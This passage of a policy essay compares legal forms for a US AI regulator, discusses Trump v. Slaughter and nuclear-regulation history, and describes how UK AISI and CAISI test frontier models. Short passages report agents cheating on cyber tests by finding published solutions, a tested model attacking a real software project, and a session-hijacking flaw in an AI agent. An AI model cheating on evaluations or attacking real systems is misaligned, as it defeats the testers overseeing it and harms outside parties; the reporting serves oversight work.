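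Rank matters because AI safety decisions affect the work of powerful secretaries. The Pentagon buys models, Commerce controls exports and the Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. An AI secretary could argue with the heads of these departments as an equal. Sanders and Casar want a "cabinet-level" agency, advised by a board of independent experts. "Cabinet-level" describes the agency's rank more than its legal form. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has often sat in the cabinet although the agency is not a department. The sponsors announced their bill before releasing its full text, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), and their summary leaves open how the agency's head would be appointed or dismissed.

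An office is quicker to create. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have written CAISI into law, moved it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and let it make rules for auditors. Bullock points out that Commerce has decades more practice at writing complicated rules than any state agency. Illinois's audits, for example, will have to follow "generally accepted" standards, but the state's law gives nobody explicit power to define them. Bullock also argues that government cannot build this kind of expertise in a few months, so it should start before the expertise is needed. Even an office that did little under an uninterested secretary would give a later secretary something to work with.

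The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes new regulators, saw some merit in this because it expected a team of technical experts inside government to produce more careful proposals. But most of the draft's main provisions, including those on CAISI, would have expired after three years, and Cato doubted that anyone could run a stable system on those terms. An office also depends heavily on the secretary above it. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

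In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) makes a tentative case for a commission with five members and a chair, because five people would deliberate more and bring more perspectives than a single head. Sunstein would let the commission write rules, demand reports, fine companies and issue emergency orders, and would have it consult the secretaries of defence and state in some cases. He leaves open whether it should have licensing power or receive funding from AI companies. He would also like the commission to be independent, to reduce political pressure, but thinks Congress probably no longer has the power to make it so.

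Representative Ro Khanna (2026) called for a federal AI agency like those for nuclear power and aeroplanes, but those two agencies take different forms. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has five commissioners, while the Federal Aviation Administration is an office in the Transportation Department, led by one administrator with a five-year term. Both can license, inspect, and shut down or ground what they regulate, so a body can have strong powers in either form.

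Congress could also give the work to existing agencies instead of creating a new one. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. The Energy Department, which would run the Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme, has laboratories whose staff are already cleared to handle weapons secrets. That programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Existing agencies have buildings, lawyers and legal powers. They also know their industries, so a bank supervisor understands better than an AI specialist what happens when a bank's software fails.

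Sector regulators' knowledge is most useful once somebody has put a model to a particular use. It helps much less with a model that escapes its developer's control before release, because no bank, hospital or airline is involved at that point and no sector regulator is responsible. Some federal body has to cover the developers themselves. Britain and the European Union each have a central office for this as well as their sector regulators. Britain's is UK AISI, which belongs to the department for science and technology, and the EU's is the European Commission's AI Office.

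### What makes an agency independent

The legal scholars Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz argued in 2013 that American agencies lie along a range, from more to less insulated from the president. Lawyers used to divide them instead into executive agencies, whose heads the president could dismiss at will, and independent agencies, whose heads the president could dismiss only for cause. A 2012 report from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, used this definition, according to Ballotpedia. Datla and Revesz compared the legal features of agencies and found none that every "independent" agency shared. The law that created the Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, contains no for-cause clause.

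Political scientist Jennifer Selin measured that range in 2015 using 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies. She used a statistical model to separate two kinds of independence. One comes from limits on whom a president can choose to lead an agency, and the other from limits on politicians' power to review its decisions. An agency can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a commission with members from both parties may still have to clear its rules with the White House.

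Besides for-cause protection, four features matter most for an AI body. Fixed terms, if staggered, keep one president from filling every seat at once. A party-balance rule limits how many members can come from the same party, which makes it likely that someone inside will object in public. Control of litigation lets the agency go to court with its own lawyers. Most agencies need the Justice Department to represent them, and the attorney general can decline. Control of budget requests means Congress sees what the agency asked for before the White House budget office cuts it.

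The table gives each type of body one point for a feature it usually has and half a point for a feature that only some bodies of that type have.

| Feature | Cabinet department | Office in a department | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| For-cause protection | 0 | 0 | 1 before June 2026; now 0 for most |
| Fixed terms | 0 | ½ (the aviation regulator has one) | 1 |
| Party balance | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Own litigation | 0 | 0 | ½ |
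| Own budget requests | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Total | 0 | ½ | 4 before June 2026; now 3 |

The commission still comes out well ahead, but its score of three is too high, because terms and party balance protect an agency much less when the president can dismiss any member mid-term. Congress could also improve the other two forms, for example by giving an office in Commerce its own lawyers or a director whose term overlaps two presidencies.

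### The ruling in Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the model for much of this design. The president appoints its five commissioners, with the Senate's consent, to staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three can belong to one party (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them that their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

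On June 29, 2026, six of the nine US Supreme Court justices sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one person, the president, that officials who use it are the president's assistants, and that a president who cannot dismiss them cannot be responsible for what they do. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings, and sues in federal court. The majority overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed FTC commissioners to be protected from dismissal.

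Roberts also argued that independent agencies are not free of politics, because removing an agency from the president's control mostly puts it under the influence of Congress, and voters no longer know whom to blame when it fails. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, called the majority's theory "half-baked" and predicted chaos, the ABA Journal reported. She pointed to the many agencies that Congress had designed to rely on nonpartisan expertise. Both arguments have some force for AI. Voters ought to be able to punish somebody if a regulator allows a dangerous model to be released, but a president facing an election may also want a popular model released before the tests are finished.

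The ruling leaves some protection in place. On the same day, the Court voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook stay on the board of the Federal Reserve while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Federal Reserve's exception rests on a history going back to the first national banks, and an AI regulator would have no such history. The Court also did not settle the status of certain specialised courts, such as the Tax Court.

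The ruling may leave more room for removal protections at bodies that only gather information. The Court recalled an older decision that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. An institute that tested models with their developers' consent and published the results might therefore keep a director who is protected from removal without cause. The argument would be weaker if the law forced companies to hand over their models. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) stresses the majority's statement that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties.

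The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under a senior official such as a secretary, from being fired at will. Earlier decisions let Congress protect some of them, but recent ones limited that protection to officers with narrow duties and no role in making policy. The head of an AI office who wrote rules for a whole industry would be very unlikely to qualify.

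Sunstein's commission would write rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders, so the courts would almost certainly strike down any clause that let the president remove its members only for cause. They would probably leave the rest of the law alone, as they have in earlier cases. The president might then control very strong powers that Congress had meant for an independent body. Congress could guard against this by having some powers lapse if the courts strike down the clause. That would be sensible for licensing but reckless for emergency orders, because there might then be nobody who could stop a dangerous model.

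Several other safeguards remain. The Senate can still refuse to confirm a nominee, and Congress can still require evidence, public comment and written reasons before an agency acts. Fixed terms are still lawful as an upper limit, so an official who wants to continue needs the Senate's approval again. The Congressional Research Service also suggests supermajority votes and quorum rules, which stop a commission from acting with too few members.

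A quorum rule could discourage a president from dismissing commissioners of the other party. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, at most three for one party, and needs four members present to act. A president who dismissed both members from the other party would be left with three loyal members, too few to act. To restore the quorum, the president would have to nominate at least one person from outside the party and persuade the Senate to accept them. However, a president who wants no regulation would welcome a commission that cannot act. Quorums therefore suit decisions that favour a company, such as granting a licence, because the model stays unreleased if the commission is paralysed. They do not suit emergency orders, which a paralysed commission could not issue.

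As a fallback, Sunstein suggests that the president publicly promise to respect for-cause protection anyway. No court would enforce the promise, but breaking it might embarrass the president who made it. The next president would be free to ignore it.

### When one body promotes and regulates

The history of nuclear regulation shows that a commission's legal form can do little to fix conflicting duties. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and keep it safe. The commission had five members with fixed terms, so it was fairly independent by the measures above. But the same commissioners who wanted reactors built also judged whether they were safe to build. In hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they had doubts about its emergency cooling rules, and critics accused it of playing down safety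 problems to protect the industry's growth.

Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate research administration, which later became part of the Energy Department, took over promotion. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety also obliges its members to keep their regulators effectively separate from any body that promotes nuclear energy, but it doesn't prescribe a commission or any other legal form.

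The Commerce Department's main business is helping American companies grow and sell abroad, which counts against putting an AI regulator there. Under the June draft, CAISI would have overseen the licensing of auditors, received reports of catastrophic risks, and made sure that international standards aligned with American interests. A secretary who had just negotiated a large export deal for a model would not welcome an order to suspend the model. Defenders of an office can reply that it would learn from contact with industry, and that Commerce already runs export controls, which often cost companies sales. As a compromise, Congress could put the regulator in Commerce but give the promotional work to other parts of the department.

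Others draw the opposite lesson from the NRC, that a regulator with no stake in an industry's success will regulate it out of existence. President Trump made this case in an executive order of May 2025, which noted that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 reactors that were later completed, and that only two of those authorised since had entered commercial operation. The order told the commission to decide on each application for a new reactor within 18 months.

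The blame for these figures is hard to assign. The NRC itself issued construction permits for some of those 133 reactors, including Palo Verde in Arizona in 1976. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, interest rates rose, and utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered from 1974 until the end of the decade. More recent evidence is clearer. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed 14 new reactors, and companies finished only two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The licence review there took about four years, while construction took more than a decade and the project cost over $30 billion. A new French reactor at Flamanville, under a different regulator, also ran more than ten years late.

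Regulation did add to the cost. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC required expensive changes to plants that were already half built. But a dozen of the licences it issued went unused, so the regulator did not stop nuclear building by itself. The NRC's record gives AI companies more reason to fear slow reviews than commissions as such. A four-year review is tolerable for a plant that will run for sixty years, but an AI model would be long obsolete by the end of one.

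Three Mile Island also tested the commission form in an emergency, and the commissioners did badly. The presidential inquiry into the accident recommended replacing them with a single administrator with a long term, whom the president could still dismiss at will. *Slaughter* now permits almost exactly that. President Carter kept the commission but authorized its chair to act alone in an emergency at a particular plant. An AI commission could copy this by having five members vote on rules and licences while letting the chair suspend a model immediately, subject to a vote by the others within a few days.

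### The cost of building a department

President Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security in June 2002. Congress passed the law that November, after months of argument over the employment rights of the department's staff, and by March 2003 most of the 22 agencies it was to absorb had moved in, with roughly 180,000 employees. The law passed quickly, but merging the agencies took far longer. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, put the department on its list of high-risk programmes in 2003, and parts of the department's financial and computer systems were still on it more than twenty years later.

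The reorganisation also disrupted bodies that had worked reasonably well. The Federal Emergency Management Agency stopped reporting directly to the president and lost some of its disaster preparation work. Congress reversed much of this after the agency responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005. It is hard to say how much the merger contributed to the failure compared with weak leadership, but the agency had spent two years adjusting to its new place when it should have been preparing for a major storm.

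An AI department that started small would mostly have to recruit its staff, because the federal government has few AI testers to transfer. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is therefore a closer precedent than a department formed by merging existing agencies. Congress created the bureau in July 2010 and it opened a year later, but a fight over its powers left it without a Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. An AI secretary could face the same delay, and under the Sanders–Casar bill advanced AI development would stay paused in the meantime.

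The Homeland Security problem would return if a department tried to absorb all of the government's AI work, including export controls from Commerce, classified cyber testing from the National Security Agency and laboratory work from Energy. The teams doing this work depend on colleagues who would remain in their current agencies. Moving the testers and rule-writers first, and having agencies lend staff for the rest, would disrupt much less of this work.

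### Political retaliation

A president who can direct a regulator can use it against a company he dislikes. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the nearest thing to a test of this worry so far, although the Pentagon was acting as a customer, not a safety regulator.

The contract dispute began because the Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth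 announced the supply-chain risk designation the same day and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

The government argued that an army cannot rely on a supplier that reserves the right to decide how the army uses its product. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such objections and that none of them would hold a veto over the department. The government also argued that it could not trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models. A federal appeals court in Washington accepted much of this on September 25, by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security work that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal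 court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic's lawyer argued at a hearing that the Pentagon could simply stop buying the model, and that the law required Hegseth to try less intrusive measures before applying a supply-risk label usually reserved for companies from adversary countries (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). The company also pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding its contractors to use it.

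A federal judge in California had already ruled for Anthropic on a parallel designation. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. The government's only written justification for its three actions was a four-page memorandum dated after two of them. The government had mainly argued that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, but it backed away from this when it became clear that no such access existed. It also conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other opaque AI model. The judge noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before declaring it a threat, and that the Pentagon kept negotiating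 with it afterwards. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers.

The two rulings can both stand because they concern different laws. The government told the appeals court that the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

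The government has the stronger argument about contracts, because any customer may refuse a product that comes with conditions. The ban on unrelated business is much harder to defend, since it had little to do with whether Claude would work in the field. A safety regulator with the same motives could do more damage than the Pentagon did, because it could keep a model from every customer in the country. Something close to this happened on June 12, when the government barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its newest model, Fable 5, and the company withdrew the model from everyone to comply. Commentators speculated about the administration's motives. Bullock leaves open whether the order was wise, but objects that the company got no due process, which also left outsiders with little to judge the order by.

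None of the three legal forms now prevents this, because the president can dismiss a secretary, an office head or a commissioner who refuses to take part. A commission still has a modest advantage, since a dissenting member can publish reasons for voting no before the president finds a replacement. Cato suggests having private auditors assess models as another check, so that officials cannot block a disfavoured company on safety claims that nobody else has examined.

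The California ruling depended mostly on procedure. The law required a written record, so the judge could compare the government's reasons with its conduct, and the record was thin. An AI law could require such a record before an order takes effect, or within days in an emergency, and require officials to apply the same test to every developer. The appeals court's decision shows that this protection is limited, because judges defer far more to officials who invoke military needs. Congress could keep civilian release decisions out of defence procurement law and specify in the statute how closely courts should review them.

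### An office in one line

The July text of the FRONTIER Act provides for an office in the Commerce Department but does little to establish it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would do nearly all the work of carrying out the Act. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, license the private auditors, receive the incident reports and advise the Secretary on emergency orders. A single line in the bill's list of definitions lets the Secretary appoint someone to the post. The bill has no section establishing the office, authorises no money for it and grants no special power to hire technical experts. The main rules would be due within 180 days of the Act's passage.

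Critics of the July text find this especially odd because the June draft gave the same duties to CAISI, an existing centre with staff, and authorised $100 million a year for it. The July text omits CAISI. A new under secretary would have to assemble an office, consult the industry and write several sets of complicated rules in six months. The office would probably miss the deadline or copy the companies' suggestions to meet it.

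The bill's sponsors could fix most of this with a few pages of amendments, and Congress often decides funding in separate legislation. The method of appointment deserves more attention than it has received. The president nominates Commerce's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill would instead let the Secretary alone choose the official who runs almost the whole system. That would save some months at the start, but it would give up Senate confirmation, one of the few checks that *Slaughter* left intact.

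## Setting up a public testing institute

Britain and the United States could set up their testing institutes quickly in 2023 because no legislature had to approve them. Three years later, neither institute has its own statute, so each depends on companies for access and on ministers for instructions.

### The British and American institutes

UK AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government had set up earlier in 2023 and staffed partly with people who had worked at AI companies. The American institute started inside NIST, which develops measurements and standards and does almost no regulation. Both were originally called "AI Safety Institutes", but their governments dropped the word "safety" from the names in 2025.

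In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a criminal misuse team shared with the Home Office, but it kept its scientists and continued to study models that might escape human control.

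In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie treated this as the same core mission under a new name. That was a fair description of the testing, which continued. The centre got its third name, CAISSI, after President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*).

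The American mandate is narrower than the British one in some ways and broader in others. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre runs unclassified evaluations and focuses on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Read strictly, that phrase would exclude dangers that nobody can demonstrate until they happen, including some kinds of loss of control. But the centre also looks for hidden backdoors in foreign models, compares American and foreign AI, and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. This last task is in tension with testing, because a finding that an American model is dangerous would help foreign governments argue for regulating it.

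| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministers' decision; no statute | Commerce Department's decision; no statute |
| Place in government | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Commerce Department, with growing White House direction |
| Mandate | Serious risks from frontier models, including misuse and loss of control | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable" security risks; assessment of foreign models; voluntary standards |
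| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Staff in mid-2026 | More than three times CAISI's | Small team; acting director since July |
| Recent published work | Evaluations of American and Chinese models; research; free testing software | Assessments of Chinese models; testing and incident guidelines |

The staffing comparison comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which found an even larger difference in influence. UK AISI works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to the work of regulators. CAISI has some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, but nobody in government or industry has to listen to them. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new models a few days before the export order of June 12, 2026 forced the company to withdraw them. Yet the order came out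 of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results apparently had little effect on it.

UK AISI is fairly close to politics, so distance from it does little to explain why the institute does better than CAISI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. These connections help the institute's scientists get a hearing in government, whereas officials have mostly used CAISI's connections to the White House to give the centre orders.

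### From access agreement to retest

An evaluation of an unreleased model starts with an agreement on which version the testers get and when, how much access they have to it, how they must protect it, and who may see the results. In a black-box test, testers send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would. In a grey-box test, they also get, for example, the model's private reasoning or a version without its safeguards. In a white-box test, they can examine the model's weights and internal calculations. For tests of its biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, along with unpublished details of how the protections worked.

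Developers can refuse to cooperate with a testing institute, or stop cooperating later. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing before release, but Politico reported the following April that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI anything close to pre-release access. Cooperation then improved, and by the end of 2024 the British and American institutes had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In August 2025, however, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its safety commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had given to UK AISI only after release.

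An institute can test a model already on the market without a special agreement. It can download the model if its weights are public, or open an ordinary account with the developer. CAISI can therefore assess Chinese models without their developers' cooperation, although its results usually come too late to affect the release.

The institute then chooses its tests. Questions about chemical weapons or computer attacks require people who know the subject and, for the most dangerous material, hold security clearances. CAISI has used outside companies for some of this work, including Scale AI for chemistry questions. But agencies that hold classified information can refuse to share it. The June 2026 executive order gave the classified benchmarks to the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), and CAISI's mandate covers unclassified evaluations.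 The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the government's knowledge of weapons and its classified intelligence give it advantages over any private tester, but that it lacks workable clearances and data-sharing arrangements for using them on AI models.

Keeping tests secret prevents developers from training a model on the answers, but it also makes it hard to tell whether officials are treating companies alike. The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished its voluntary testing framework, but it did not release the document, the measurements or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, Senator Mark Warner's office announced a letter in which five Democratic senators asked how the administration judges whether a model threatens national security (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026,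 *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*). Officials could keep the questions secret and still publish the subjects, the scoring method and the result that would worry them.

Testing takes computing power, engineers and time. An agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) may work for hours on a single problem, and testers have to run it several times to see how reliably it succeeds. They also have to review what it did, because a high score can be misleading. CAISI has described agents that cheated on its cyber tests, for example by finding published solutions on the internet. The test environment also has to be secure. In July 2026, a model that UK AISI was testing with internet access attacked a real software project. The company controls the schedule. Even if it grants the 30 days of access that the June order encourages, it may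 be changing the model in the final week, which would leave the testers with results for a version nobody will use.

The developer normally sees the findings before anyone outside government. This private report is often the most useful part of an evaluation because the company can still fix the problem. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to fix the flaws, and said it did so within one business day. A developer has less reason to accept a finding that its whole model is too dangerous to release, and neither institute can force it to.

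Either the company or the ministers who oversee the institute may block publication of its findings. The company can insist on confidentiality in the access agreement. Ministers can cite security, sometimes with good reason, since a detailed account of how testers broke a safeguard would help others break it. That risk justifies withholding the method for a while, but it is a poor reason to withhold the fact that the safeguard failed.

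The institute should also retest a model after the developer changes it or adds safeguards, so it needs access that continues after release. The US Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable after the company strengthened their safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Without a published retest, outsiders cannot tell how much safer the models became. Companies update models frequently, so the institute has to decide which changes are large enough to justify a retest.

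### Recent evaluations and what they changed

In July 2026 CAISI published a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It covered cyberattacks, mathematics, software engineering and science. CAISI concluded that the model probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was well behind the best closed American models. The model also resisted some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models, though NIST (2026) adds that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

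CAISI places models on a scale where 400 points represents a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves half the tasks, its odds are one to one. A model 400 points lower has odds of one to ten and should solve about 9%. The scale allows comparisons between models that took different tests, but it compresses many abilities into one number, so a model with a mediocre score can still be exceptional at something dangerous.

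The GLM-5.2 assessment did not change the release. Z.ai had put out the model on June 16, a month before CAISI published.

CAISI and UK AISI also jointly examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write software exploits or conduct cyberattacks. CAISI acknowledged that the estimate of its cyber ability was less certain because it rested on one benchmark with 41 tasks. If a model solves half of 41 independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. With 400 tasks, it would be about five points. Neither government has authority over Moonshot, and the finding did not keep K3 off the market.

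In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had succeeded on 73% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks. The testers also gave the model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding three times and averaging 22 steps per attempt. No defenders responded to the intrusion, so the test probably overstates the model's chances against a well-protected company. Anthropic had already limited the model to selected partners when the institute published, so the report did not cause that restriction.

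UK AISI uses similar tasks for open-weight models. When it evaluated the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it graded the tasks from "technical non-expert" (someone like a data analyst with little cyber knowledge) to "expert". Results graded by human skill are easier for a minister to use than a score on an abstract scale, because they suggest how many more people could carry out an attack with the model's help.

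OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the release that government testing most plausibly affected, though no public evaluation explains how. In June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The company announced a general release for July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, but a White House official said that no permission was needed or granted and that such decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but less than two weeks earlier Commerce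 had used export controls to force a rival's models off the market.

### Pressure from companies and ministers

Critics of voluntary access worry that a company will withhold its next model from an institute that publishes bad news. There is no public case of a company cutting off UK AISI or CAISI for doing so. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered, which is some evidence against the worry. The documents list none from CAISI, but they are an incomplete record of what government testers told the companies.

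This evidence is weaker than it looks, because finding a flaw that a company can fix helps the company, and mentioning the flaw afterwards makes it look responsible. A harder case would be a report, published the week before launch, that a flagship model was unsafe to sell. Neither institute seems to have produced one. A company could retaliate quietly by sending the institute its next model two days before release instead of four weeks. An institute that feared this might soften its wording without being asked.

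Political redirection is much better documented, and none of the 2026 examples at CAISI required a change in law. The White House itself removed the first of the two directors CAISI lost that year, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns. In May, Commerce deleted a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

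In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. The move could get test results to decision-makers faster. It would also make it harder for the testers to report that a request to hold back a model was unnecessary, because they would be working under the two officials whose offices had made such a request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6.

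Members of both parties objected to the publishing pause. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios at the end of June, arguing that publication helps the United States compete (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August, Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify the pause, the missing web page and the changes of leadership. ABC News reported that OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

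CAISI still publishes some work, although some reports suggest it has stopped altogether. NIST's publication list includes the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and work on a later Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. It also includes a guide to preparing for incidents during training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much a model improves people's abilities, open for comment until February 2027. But the recent model assessments are all of Chinese models, so the public now learns more from its government about those than about the American models that most Americans use. Khanna complained that even these assessments no longer covered propaganda and censorship, although CAISI was supposed to study both under the president's own AI Action Plan.

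A statute would help with part of this. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write CAISI's current work into law, making the centre harder to abolish. It would also commission a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Neither step would necessarily stop a secretary from delaying a report. The draft Great American AI Act shows the limits of legal status, because it would have the Commerce Secretary choose CAISI's director, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. A clause requiring CAISI to publish its main findings within, say, 60 days of a model's release would protect its work better than legal status alone. The clause could also require officials who withhold something for security reasons to tell Congress what they withheld and why.

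### Other national institutes

Several governments have put their institutes further from ministers. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute in 2024. India chose a central hub with research spread among universities and other partners. Canada's institute, which also uses the acronym CAISI, runs part of its research through CIFAR, an independent research organisation, and part through the government's National Research Council. A minister would find it harder to suppress a university professor's paper than an official's report. But university researchers rarely have security clearances, and American companies have less reason to send them an unreleased model.

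Japan placed its institute in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on computer security and skills. Several ministries jointly direct the institute, which has concentrated on testing guides and coordination. South Korea set up its institute in 2024 inside a government-funded electronics laboratory, then gave it a legal basis in the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. That basis is firmer than those of UK AISI and CAISI, but it does not automatically give the institute access to models built in California.

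Smaller institutes can make up for some of these weaknesses by working together. An international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, has published shared testing practices and run joint exercises. Singapore's institute, for example, has worked on testing models in several languages, where safeguards developed mainly in English may fail.

### Combining testing with regulation

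*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, 2024) compares nine auditing and evaluation systems from other industries to help decide which AI tests a government should run itself. Based on how risky the product is, how sensitive the information is, and how expensive it is to verify a company's claims, it recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially grey-box and white-box ones. Private firms under public supervision could handle black-box tests and audits of management and security. The paper also argues that public bodies need extensive access to models and facilities, and perhaps hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union.

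Those recommendations fit what the institutes do best. UK AISI's most useful findings about safeguards have depended on information that a company would hesitate to give a commercial auditor with other clients. But a public tester does not have to be a regulator, and Stein's reasons for public testing apply whether or not it is one.

The main argument for separating the testing institute from the regulator is that engineers will speak more freely about a model's weaknesses to scientists who cannot fine their employer. American aviation supplies some evidence. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration set up a programme for pilots to report safety problems, but many pilots distrusted it because the same agency could punish them. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976 and still collects them. The comparison is imperfect, since a pilot risks a career and an AI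 company mostly risks money, but both have a similar incentive to stay quiet.

Separating testing from the power to block products also protects the science. If a test result can block a product worth billions of dollars, the company's lawyers will dispute the assumptions behind it. Testers may then choose methods that are easy to defend in court over newer ones that are more likely to find a problem. An institute without the power to block products can publish a tentative result with a 15-point margin of error and improve the test the next month.

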